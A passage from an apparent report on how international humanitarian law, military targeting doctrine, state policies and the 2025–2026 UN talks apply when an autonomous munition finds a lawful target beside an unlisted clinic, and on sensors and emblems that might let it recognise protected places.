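The law also forbids denying quarter, which means conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using autonomous weapons that target people but cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless casualty may break this rule, especially when they are used in swarms, because the user could expect them to strike many soldiers who were already out of the fight.

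### Protected target, protected neighbour, misused hospital

The legally required response depends on how the protected entity relates to the target.

An attack must stop once it becomes apparent that the target itself is protected. If an ambulance was mistaken for a military truck, for example, the attack must stop however valuable the truck would have been as a target.

The air-defence vehicle remains a lawful target even with the clinic ten metres away. Under the proportionality rule, the attack can lawfully continue, even if the attacker expects civilians to die, as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Programming a munition to abort near every hospital is therefore stricter than the treaty requires.

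Even when the expected harm is proportionate, the attacker must take feasible steps to reduce it. If the queue will be gone in ten minutes and the vehicle shows no sign of moving, striking now may be unlawful. It could also be unlawful if the munition could follow the vehicle to an open road. Article 57(3) also requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If a second air-defence vehicle offering a similar advantage were in an empty field, the attacker would have to choose that one.

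In the third case, someone may be misusing the hospital. A hospital can lose its special protection if people use it for acts that are harmful to the enemy and outside its humanitarian function, such as firing rockets from the roof. Under Article 13 of the Protocol and matching rules in the Geneva Conventions, the protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and those inside have ignored it. Many military lawyers accept an exception for troops who are under fire from the building.

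Medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and a clinic may hold wounded soldiers and rifles that medics have taken from them. None of these counts as a harmful act, but a sensor could easily detect any of them, so a rifle at the clinic door is not a reason to treat the clinic as a target. A munition also cannot easily deliver a warning or find out whether anyone heeded it. Unless people have already warned the hospital and checked whether the warning was heeded, the munition's lawful options against the hospital itself are to pause or abort. Even after a hospital has lost its protection, its patients still count in the proportionality assessment.

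Article 57(2)(c) contains a separate, more general duty to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The ICRC notes that an attacker may have to choose another weapon if using an autonomous one would make such a warning impossible.

### How sure an attacker must be

Sensor data will often be ambiguous. Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects, but only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, so it does not cover a tank-shaped object in a field.

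The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules. The strictest reading, in a 1987 ICRC commentary on the Protocol, is that even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information. Critics rejected this as unworkable because, as Sari explains, intelligence in war is rarely complete. The national positions he collects are considerably looser.

To show how much they differ, the last column below applies each one to a truck that an analyst considers 70 percent likely to be military and 30 percent likely to be an ambulance. The percentages are illustrative and do not come from any manual.

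| State | Standard | May the attacker strike at 70 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Probably not, since 30 percent seems substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target | Yes, on this test alone |
| France | "Reasonable certainty" | Probably not |
| Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably not |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than "mere speculation" | Unclear |

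Only Norway's wording translates directly into a number. The table also leaves out part of the American position. In July 2023, the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This places the burden where the Protocol does, but again without a figure.

Sari thinks the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would cause, so he considers it a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. This is sensible for a person deciding about one truck but awkward for a munition, because someone has to choose its threshold before launch, without knowing whether the munition will encounter an empty truck on a mountain road or a full one outside a school. A commander could set the threshold separately for each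 mission, or the software could apply a higher threshold in populated places.

In the yard, the target is plainly a military vehicle, and the doubt is about the building next to it. That doubt affects the estimate of civilian harm. If the attacker presumes that the building is civilian and has people inside, those people count in the proportionality assessment, and the attack becomes harder to justify.

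### Whether a machine may make these judgments

Nobody in this dispute thinks that a machine can bear legal responsibility. They disagree about which tasks people may hand over to it.

#### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC's reasoning runs as follows:

1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine.
2. By definition, an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention after activation.
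3. People must therefore make their legal assessments before activation.
4. At that point, they do not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They must therefore satisfy themselves that every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be lawful.

The last step is feasible only under tight limits. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to limited areas and periods. Under those limits, the munition would not have been flying over a neighbourhood with a clinic.

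The first premise rests partly on the wording of Article 57, which refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and partly on the kind of judgment involved. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. His movements would look the same on camera whatever his motive. He keeps his protection if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, but if he is stealing them to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as he does so.

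Sari objects to the third step. He argues that verification concerns the particular thing the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. He supports this with the treaty's reference to "the objectives to be attacked", with national manuals and with war crimes judgments that examined individual incidents. When someone activates an autonomous weapon, there is no particular object yet, so nobody can complete the verification. If only people may verify targets, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

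The ICRC's fourth step suggests a reply. It requires the user to know about everything in the area that could trigger the weapon, including lorries, and not just about a class of targets. Someone who has established that only enemy warships could trigger the weapon in a certain stretch of sea tonight knows something about whichever ship it hits. This reply works where nothing else in the area could trigger the weapon and the weapon is reliable. It fails over a town, and the ICRC would say that this is why the weapon should not be used there.

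#### Sari's argument, and two real weapons

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a potential target is legally a military objective, and confirming that what is about to be hit is what was assessed. He calls the last task individuation, which corresponds to positive identification, the check soldiers make just before they fire. He then examines who performs each task in attacks using two Israeli weapons.

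The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that attacks radars. It flies to a set area, circles, and compares any radar emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. When it finds a match, it dives. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts automatically. The operator makes the legal decision before launch, determining that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and setting how close a match must be. The munition gathers some of the information, assesses the match and identifies the individual radar. Sari regards this as a modest delegation because the emission the munition detects is also what defines the target category.

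Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software trained to recognise types of target. In its standard use, the operator assigns each bomb a particular target, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. Sari imagines sending a similar weapon to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. People would still decide which categories are lawful targets, but the weapon would classify each object it found, rank the candidates and track the chosen one until impact.

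He sees three reasons why this hands over more of the duty. The software relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Time passes between detection and impact, so the software has to keep tracking the right object. And if the software could adjust its own target profiles or thresholds, it would begin to redefine the legal category as well as apply it.

For the clinic, the comparison is almost reversed, because a weapon that is good at verifying its target may be useless for assessing proportionality. The Harpy's verification is more dependable, but it works by matching radar emissions and cannot detect a queue of patients. The camera-guided weapon is more likely to confuse an ambulance with a military truck, but it at least has the building in view.

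Sari recognises the gap. He argues that proportionality cannot apply until there is a specific target, which for an autonomous weapon means after activation, and he gives those responsible three options:

- They can bring people back in to make the assessment, which slows the attack and requires the weapon to share its sensor data.
- They can leave it to the machine, although he notes near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI is not up to it.
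- They can program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or their property.

The third option avoids the legal judgment but makes the weapon much less useful. It is also difficult to apply fully, because almost any strike in a town will damage something civilian, even if only a garden wall.

He presents disengagement as one way for planners to manage legal risk and does not connect it to the duty in 57(2)(b). This is a gap in his account, because stopping is compulsory once a weapon has detected something that would make the strike unlawful. His own reasoning suggests how to fill the gap. If the machine identifies the individual target because nobody else is in a position to, a mistake about that target will also show up there first, so the machine needs to be able to act on it.

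Defenders of the ICRC's view could object that matching is not the same as verifying. A landmine matches weights, but nobody would say it verifies that the person stepping on it is a soldier. Sari distinguishes the Harpy from a mine because the Harpy actively searches for targets, but searching does not make the final match any more of a legal judgment. His better reply is that software that withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a proper threshold gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. For him, the question is whether it does so well enough, and a mine plainly does not.

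In his view, if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, all else being equal. He would allow complete delegation to the system only if it can meet the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

#### The argument that the law requires no human judgment

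Jensen goes further, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it. He thinks the proper standard is the best possible application of the law, not necessarily the best that humans can manage. He finds no agreement among states to the contrary. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires a degree of human control over target selection, while Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means but should not be an end in itself.

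He also argues that ordinary attacks involve less human judgment than the critics suppose. He borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through cloud. The pilot cannot see the target and makes no legal assessment of it, relying instead on the staff who approved it, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system.

The example shows that judgment can be spread across many people, as Ekelhof concludes, but it does not show that an attack can do without judgment. Somebody assessed that target, with a lawyer in the room, before the pilot took off, whereas with an autonomous weapon nobody has assessed the particular vehicle or the yard it is standing in.

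Jensen quotes a more technical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Software learns from labelled examples, but terms such as "excessive" are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that commanders can weigh the context and defend their decisions afterwards. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could produce the precise labels the software would need. Jensen answers that this is a limit of technology, not a legal prohibition, and that a state may not field a weapon that cannot apply the rules. This preserves his argument but makes it conditional on what machines can do. He writes that they may one day perform the analysis as well as people or better. Until someone shows that they can, his reading of Article 57 does not permit an army to rely on the munition to perform that analysis for the clinic.

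### Automatic deactivation

A manufacturer might fit the munition with a mechanism that switches it off whenever the camera detects a medical emblem. The ICRC concludes that such features, including self-deactivation mechanisms and sensor-based fuses, do not by themselves satisfy an attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions given before an attack are not enough on their own either, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues afterwards.

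If two autonomous weapons are available and only one lets an operator intervene quickly and switch it off, the law may still require the attacker to choose that one. The ICRC holds that designers should build in this kind of supervision, and that a weapon that does not allow it needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. Because the backup acts only at the end of the mission, it would not protect a clinic that the weapon encounters partway through.

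Sari and Jensen would give a reliable mechanism more credit than the ICRC does, since both care more about how well a task is done than about who does it. But they could accept the ICRC's conclusion here without giving up their positions, because an emblem detector covers only one of several precautions. It does not update the register or choose a quieter hour for the attack. If a reconnaissance drone was available that morning and the attacker could safely have used it to see over the yard wall, the attacker still had to send it.

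## What military rules and state policies already prescribe

Armed forces have written procedures for carrying out the legal duties of verification and proportionality, but they designed most of them for targets that a person picks. Their few rules for autonomous weapons mainly limit where and how long the weapons operate, so both sets of rules can fail to protect a clinic within those limits.

### Approving a target under NATO doctrine

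NATO describes its targeting procedure in a doctrine publication called AJP-3.9. The American equivalent is Joint Publication 3-60. Sari traces how a target passes through a series of filters in the NATO version. If staff already knew where the air-defence vehicle was, it would go through four main steps:

1. Development: analysts identify and locate the vehicle, describe it, and assess what it contributes to the enemy's operations. If the description is complete enough, they add the vehicle to a list of candidates. Other staff check that the intelligence is accurate and current.
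2. Validation: staff decide whether the vehicle is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. They then put it on the Joint Target List, the Restricted Target List or the no-strike list.
3. Approval: staff rank the validated targets, match weapons to them and assess proportionality. Approved targets go to the units that will attack them.
4. Positive identification: just before attacking, the crew must confirm, by eye, electronic sensors or other means, that the vehicle in view is the validated one.

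The step at which staff should find an unlisted protected entity depends on where the entity is. If they have mistaken a school for part of a naval base, as at Minab, they should discover the mistake when they check the intelligence or review the target's validation. They should find the clinic next to a lawful target during approval, because they cannot assess proportionality without studying the surroundings. A medical convoy that arrives ten minutes before the strike can be found only at the end, and even then positive identification establishes only that the vehicle is the right one. A crew could complete it correctly without looking over the wall, although the law would still require them to stop if they noticed the convoy and the expected harm was excessive.

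For targets that turn up too late for this process, NATO and the United States use a faster one, called dynamic targeting, in which people apply the same criteria with less time and paperwork. According to the 2018 edition of the American publication, as Sari quotes it, staff may describe these targets less fully before an attack. This makes the clinic easier to miss, but someone still considers a particular vehicle in a particular place.

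### When the platform picks the individual target

An army that sends a munition to find any hostile air-defence vehicle in an area can develop and validate only a category of target. Its lawyers can confirm that such vehicles are military objectives, and its engineers can test the target profile, but nobody can inspect the strike location beforehand because it is not yet known. To assess proportionality, staff would have to consider every place in the area where such a vehicle might stop.

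Positive identification changes the most, because no individual vehicle has been validated for the munition to compare with the one in view. The munition compares it with the target profile instead, and this comparison does not cover nearby buildings.

Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only tasks near the end of the process for the foreseeable future, because a munition carries much less processing power than a headquarters. This division of labour is sensible for finding vehicles but awkward for protecting clinics, because the newest evidence about the surroundings reaches the munition, the part of the system least able to interpret it.

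Planners could compensate by surveying the whole search area before launch, by excluding its built-up parts, or by having the munition send a picture to a person before it dives. The NATO process allows all of these measures but does not specify which ones an autonomous weapon needs.

### Building and loading a no-strike list

In the NATO process, staff who find that a candidate target is protected can move it to the no-strike list. This only covers places someone has considered attacking. Nobody would have nominated the clinic as a target, so someone has to search for protected places separately.

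American practice provides for such a search. The main public source is the 2009 version of an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. Intelligence staff at the regional commands compile the no-strike list alongside the target lists. They use military databases and information from other agencies and aid organisations, such as the coordinates that MSF sent before the Kunduz strike. The instruction puts hospitals, embassies and places of worship in the more sensitive of two categories of protected places, and ordinary housing in the other. Staff can remove a place from the list if it has lost its protection, for example a church that soldiers are using as a barracks.

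The list therefore depends on people who notice changes and enter them.

The public instruction is written for headquarters staff who look things up. An autonomous munition needs a file instead, and the instruction does not specify how old that file may be at launch, how wide a margin to draw around each building, or who checks that the export is complete. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, covers the problem in general terms. Before the department fields such a weapon, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. A programme manager could reasonably treat the no-strike file as one of those inputs and set a maximum age for it, but the directive does not set one.

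### Estimating collateral damage

The same instruction explains how American staff estimate harm to civilians near a target. They start with a simple, cautious test and move to more detailed ones only if that test fails.

At the lowest of the five levels, staff draw a hazard area around the target, using a generous radius for the general class of weapon. If no civilian or protected building lies inside it, the estimate is finished. If one does, they repeat the test with the radius for a more specific weapon, then with a particular warhead and fuze. At the fourth level, they consider how well neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast, and whether a different angle or a delayed fuze would reduce the damage. At the fifth, they estimate casualties from the type of building, the time of day and the likely number of people inside. If that estimate exceeds the threshold set for the campaign,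 the decision goes to a more senior commander.

This can partly protect a clinic that nobody has listed. If the records show the building as a private house, staff will still count it as civilian and might estimate that five people are inside. The actual number might be forty, with more queuing outside, so the estimate would be far too low, but not zero. A no-strike check would not flag the building.

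According to the instruction, the estimate does not account for passing civilians whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as people in cars on a nearby road. Staff can use the method to estimate the harm to a household at midday, but not to a convoy that arrives after launch.

The method also requires a location. For a munition that chooses its own target, staff can run the estimate for sample points in the search area, or assume the vehicle is on the most densely populated street. The second approach protects civilians better, but it would rule out the mission in most towns. The munition could also store the results as a map of places where it must not strike.

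### The American civilian harm programme since 2025

In August 2022, the Department of Defense adopted an action plan on civilian harm that was meant to supply the staff needed to produce accurate lists and estimates. The plan provided for teams to give commanders a better picture of civilian life in the area of operations, and for people to challenge the assumptions behind a proposed target. Congress wrote the programme's research and training centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law that year. In December 2023, the department put the wider policy into a standing instruction.

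In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the department's new leadership planned to close the programme's offices. The department then made the deep staff cuts that an unnamed official described after Minab. A centre protected by statute can still lose its staff, so the written rules now describe more checking than the remaining people can probably do. Autonomous weapons make this shortage worse because more of the checking has to happen before launch.

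### Directive 3000.09: terminate or obtain operator input

Of the rules written for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 comes closest to prescribing a response. Testing and procedures must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive defines an operator as a person, so other software cannot provide that input.

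The January 2023 wording is wider than the Department of Defense's 2012 original, which mentioned only the timeframe. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the department also softened one requirement, from measures that "ensure" this behaviour to measures that provide sufficient confidence in it.

A smaller change affects weapons whose communication links are jammed. The 2023 text requires a weapon to "obtain" operator input, where the 2012 text required it only to "seek" that input. On a literal reading, a munition that requested input and received no reply might have satisfied the old rule, but under the new one it has to abort or keep waiting.

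The department's copy of the 2023 text carries no later amendment, and Sari was still citing that version in August 2026.

#### Does it cover the clinic?

If the munition's permitted time runs out during its approach, the clause plainly applies. The clinic case is harder because the vehicle is inside the box, there is time left, and nothing prevents the munition from completing the engagement. On a narrow reading, the condition for aborting or pausing has not been met.

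The narrow reading is the safer assumption for predicting how a weapon will behave, because software cannot check an intention that nobody wrote down. A lawyer might later prefer a broader reading, which relies on the words about other constraints and about intent. No commander intended to kill patients, so one could argue that an attack beside an unlisted clinic is outside the constraints the commander had in mind.

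Other parts of the directive are relevant to the case but do not settle it. Before formal development, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". The glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and the department wants to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. But the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The directive therefore does not require the munition to abort at every unfamiliar roof.

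Someone specifying a weapon can close the gap without a new directive by writing the missing condition as an operational constraint. For example, the constraint could allow the munition to attack only where its sensors have examined the surroundings and found no sign of a medical facility. If the munition detects a red crescent, it cannot complete the engagement within its constraints, so the duty to abort or obtain input applies. This works only if the sensors can detect such signs.

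The directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating an autonomous weapon's functions, but it does not require every such weapon to have a supervising operator. It defines a class of operator-supervised weapons whose operators can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attack are exempt from the special senior review. A munition that hunts vehicles beyond the front line would need that review, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

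### Britain, China and Türkiye

The British government's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts both real-time supervision and setting a system's operational parameters as forms of involvement, so a munition with no communications link could comply if its parameters were tight enough. The policy sets no general rule that a person must be able to stop every weapon in flight.

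In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's more recent plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If nobody records that a strike hit a clinic, the clinic may still be missing from the next mission's data.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China said that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. It listed being impossible to stop once started as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. On its face, this is stricter than the British policy, because preset parameters cannot replace the ability to suspend. However, the paper states a diplomatic position, which may differ from the rules Chinese forces follow. It also leaves unclear how to classify a munition that its operator could stop at launch but can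 no longer reach because of jamming.

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that references to human control and judgment create no standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Even the Chinese position deals only with whether a person can stop the weapon. An operator who can stop it will not do so to protect the clinic unless something draws their attention to the building.

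### The UN rolling text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The Dutch chair collected these in a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

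The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
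- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it contains a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Because the third measure says "and/or", a munition that nobody can contact satisfies it by destroying itself when its fuel runs low, which is too late to protect the clinic.

The measure on mission parameters could even hinder protection of the clinic. If the munition detects the clinic and adds a temporary no-strike zone around it, the software has changed a mission parameter without human involvement, and the text does not distinguish between tightening the limits and loosening them. The drafters were presumably worried about weapons loosening their own limits. A designer can avoid the problem by having a person approve a rule for withholding fire before launch, so that the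 munition applies an existing parameter rather than changing one.

These measures do not specify what a weapon should do when it encounters a protected entity, but the text requires users to comply with the legal rules on precautions, which include the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

By July 2026, the chair had put the elements into a draft report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it dropped a limit on targets. The ICRC read earlier versions as confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It wanted that limit back because other objects, such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers, can regain protection before the strike. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

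Restoring the limit on targets would help the bus passengers, whose changed status would otherwise be missing from the mission data. The clinic would still be at risk, because the limit would allow attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as an air-defence vehicle.

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text two days later. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticises the final report for not fully reflecting the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

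### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 member states then had to decide what to do with the text by consensus, which lets any one of them block a decision. At the review conference in Geneva that November, they agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The states did not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

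Support for going further had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The paper they submitted to the CCW (2025) lists France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Pakistan among them, but not the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the conference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots gives a higher total in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which includes states that are merely open to negotiating one.

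Supporters of a binding instrument argue that states did not write the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that existing law already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Türkiye has also opposed using the expert group's work as a step towards such an instrument.

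Existing law requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But existing law does not specify where an autonomous weapon may search, for how long, or whether a person must be able to communicate with it. Those limits largely determine whether a person or the weapon will detect a clinic missing from the mission data in time. Voluntary norms could set the same limits, though a state under pressure in a war could drop them more easily than treaty obligations.

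### What each instrument requires at the clinic

The table covers a case in which the munition has found a lawful target beside a clinic missing from its mission data, and the target is inside the munition's permitted area and time.

| Instrument | Prescribes | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJP-3.9 and Joint Publication 3-60 | Positive identification of the target before attack | Continuing beside a civilian building if the expected harm is proportionate | What a platform does about a neighbour that staff never assessed |
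| US no-strike and collateral damage instruction | Checks by staff before the attack, with referral upwards if expected casualties are too high | Continuing after the required approval | The response to a place or person that staff did not know about |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Abort, or pause for operator input, if the weapon cannot stay within its set constraints | Continuing once an operator has given input | The response inside those constraints, unless someone has made nearby protected entities one of them |
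| British policy of 2022 | Human involvement suited to the context | Real-time supervision or preset parameters | Abort, pause or continue |
| Chinese position of 2022 | That people can suspend the weapon at any time | Autonomous operation under human control | What should prompt a person to suspend it, and what happens if the link fails |
| GGE on LAWS rolling text, December 2025 | Compliance with existing law, including precautions in attack | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Which response the weapon itself should make |
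| CCW decision of November 2026 | Two years of work on an instrument | A binding or a non-binding result | All three responses |

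## Noticing that something is protected or unknown

A rule such as "abort near a medical facility" has no effect until another part of the software detects a medical facility. If the munition fails to detect a clinic, the attack continues without anyone deciding that it should.

Before a weapon can respond to a clinic missing from its mission data, the clinic must be in view of a sensor that can pick up whatever makes it recognisable. The software must then separate the clinic from the background and either label it or mark it as unfamiliar while there is still time to turn away. Profile matching alone does none of this, so designers have to add a search for reasons not to strike. They can train the software to recognise protected things, arrange for protected places to transmit a signal, or have the software flag whatever it cannot classify.

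### Recognising a known type or emblem

An object detector is a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. It draws its own boxes on new pictures and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Engineers set a threshold, and the system ignores boxes that score below it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more clinics but also mistakes more painted sheds for clinics.

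In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) applied a standard object detector to video of a mobile military hospital. The detector put boxes around the tents and trucks, and separate boxes around the red crosses. If a cross's box lies inside a tent's box, a simple rule can label the tent as marked. They also show trials with people surrendering, and suggest looking for a change over time, such as a person dropping a gun and then raising both hands. Their example frames show that the method can work, but they don't give error rates to show how often it does.

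There appears to be no public benchmark for spotting protective emblems from the air. The April 2026 Just Security article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that emblems seem to be missing from the training data of military targeting software, and that American test procedures therefore do not check for them. It adds that the Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. The claim about training data is weaker, because outsiders can only infer what those datasets contain.

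The closest public measurements are for objects in general, rather than protected ones. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors that search for whatever a user types in, so a planner could in principle type "hospital". The test set contained 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The best detector found 24.7 percent of the objects and raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Another detector found only 2.3 percent of the objects when its prompts began with "Aerial view of", though 93 percent of its detections were correct.

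The same detector scored about 15 times better when its prompts named only the categories present in each picture, so much of its poor performance came from confusing categories. A weapon's prompts could not be tailored this way because no one would know in advance what each picture would contain, although a short list of protected types might help. None of the five detectors had been trained on aerial images, and a developer would normally add such training. The results therefore reveal little about how well a purpose-built detector could perform, but they are a good reason not to put an off-the-shelf one in a weapon.

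Even with better training, a detector would have trouble recognizing places that are protected because of how people use them. It can learn the outline of an ambulance, but a clinic in a private house looks like any other house.

#### Emblems in daylight and in the dark

Emblems are meant to solve this problem by showing what a building is used for, but the standard ones rely on colour, and a thermal camera records differences in temperature. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explains that an ordinary red cross does not show up on a thermal camera because the cross and its white background are the same temperature.

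The ICRC, where Loye was a technical adviser, tried making crosses from adhesive tape that reflects heat strongly. In November 1995, a Swiss army aircraft filmed four flags, 2 to 10 metres across, on a roof, and the results were encouraging by day and by night. Small crosses were harder to see, and dew reduced their visibility. At sea, rain and thick cloud made it difficult to identify a cross of 1.3 square metres on a lifeboat. Cameras have improved since then, but a hospital still needs the special tape, which dew can still cover.

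A visible emblem is also no use if nobody looks for it or acts on it. According to Devitt and colleagues, the Saudi-led coalition mistakenly attacked hospitals in Yemen that had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent. Most of those attacks came from dynamic targeting, which is a faster process.

#### Protected things without a mark

Most protected people and places carry no emblem. The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols provide none for an ordinary home, school or family car, so the school at Minab would not have had one even if every record had been correct. Many aid organisations use their own logos, which a detector trained on red crosses would not recognise. Just Security points out that aid workers also travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, which makes them resemble soldiers.

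Legally, an emblem only helps others identify protection that already exists. Software can therefore treat a red crescent as a reason to stop, but must not treat the absence of one as evidence that a building is military. Designers could easily build in this mistake. If a system weighs evidence for and against striking, and counts "no emblem found" in favour, it slightly strengthens the case for striking nearly every house in a town.

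### Receiving a signal of protection

A hospital could also carry a machine-readable signal. The most developed project of this kind is the ICRC's digital emblem. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes it as a mark to show cyber operators that digital assets, such as a hospital's computer systems, should be left alone, so it would not help the clinic by the yard.

The emblem relies on a digital signature. Whoever runs the hospital's network publishes a short statement that it is protected, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing a valid one requires the secret key. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that in July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and that testing and refining it will take several years.

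Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, a draft from that month, list what such an emblem needs in war:

- Attackers must be able to confirm that it is genuine and belongs to the system carrying it.
- They must be able to check it secretly. Otherwise the check would warn the target, and attackers would stop checking.
- Its users must be able to remove it without trace if they think it is attracting attacks.
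- A state or another competent body must authorise its use, but no central authority may control the whole scheme.

The current design also requires each emblem to identify its asset by an internet domain name. A munition with a building in view has no way to determine the building's domain name. The draft mentions emblems tied to a physical location as possible future work.

Progress towards a standard is slow. The working group belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It has to produce the requirements, a general architecture and a protocol, in that order. It had planned the final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025, but the requirements were still a draft in July 2026. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a technical report called *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* due in January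 2028.

States would also have to write the emblem into the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol. Swissinfo notes a precedent from the 1970s, when states adopted a flashing blue light for medical aircraft because nobody could see the red cross on the fuselage at night.

#### A beacon for physical weapons

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose a signal that missiles and drones could detect. For a fixed hospital, it would work like this:

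1. A beacon at the hospital emits a radar signal, to which the weapon's software gives priority over other signals.
2. The weapon calculates the beacon's position from the signal and its own satellite position.
3. It queries a database to find out whether a protected facility is registered there.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon stops its attack and leaves the area.

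This proposal is untested. Its database step needs a working link and, like a no-strike list, misses any clinic that nobody has registered. A human would step in when a signal is missing or unclear. Hinck and colleagues put the range of electronic tags at a few metres to about 2 kilometres, and at the shorter distances a diving munition would have almost no time to turn away.

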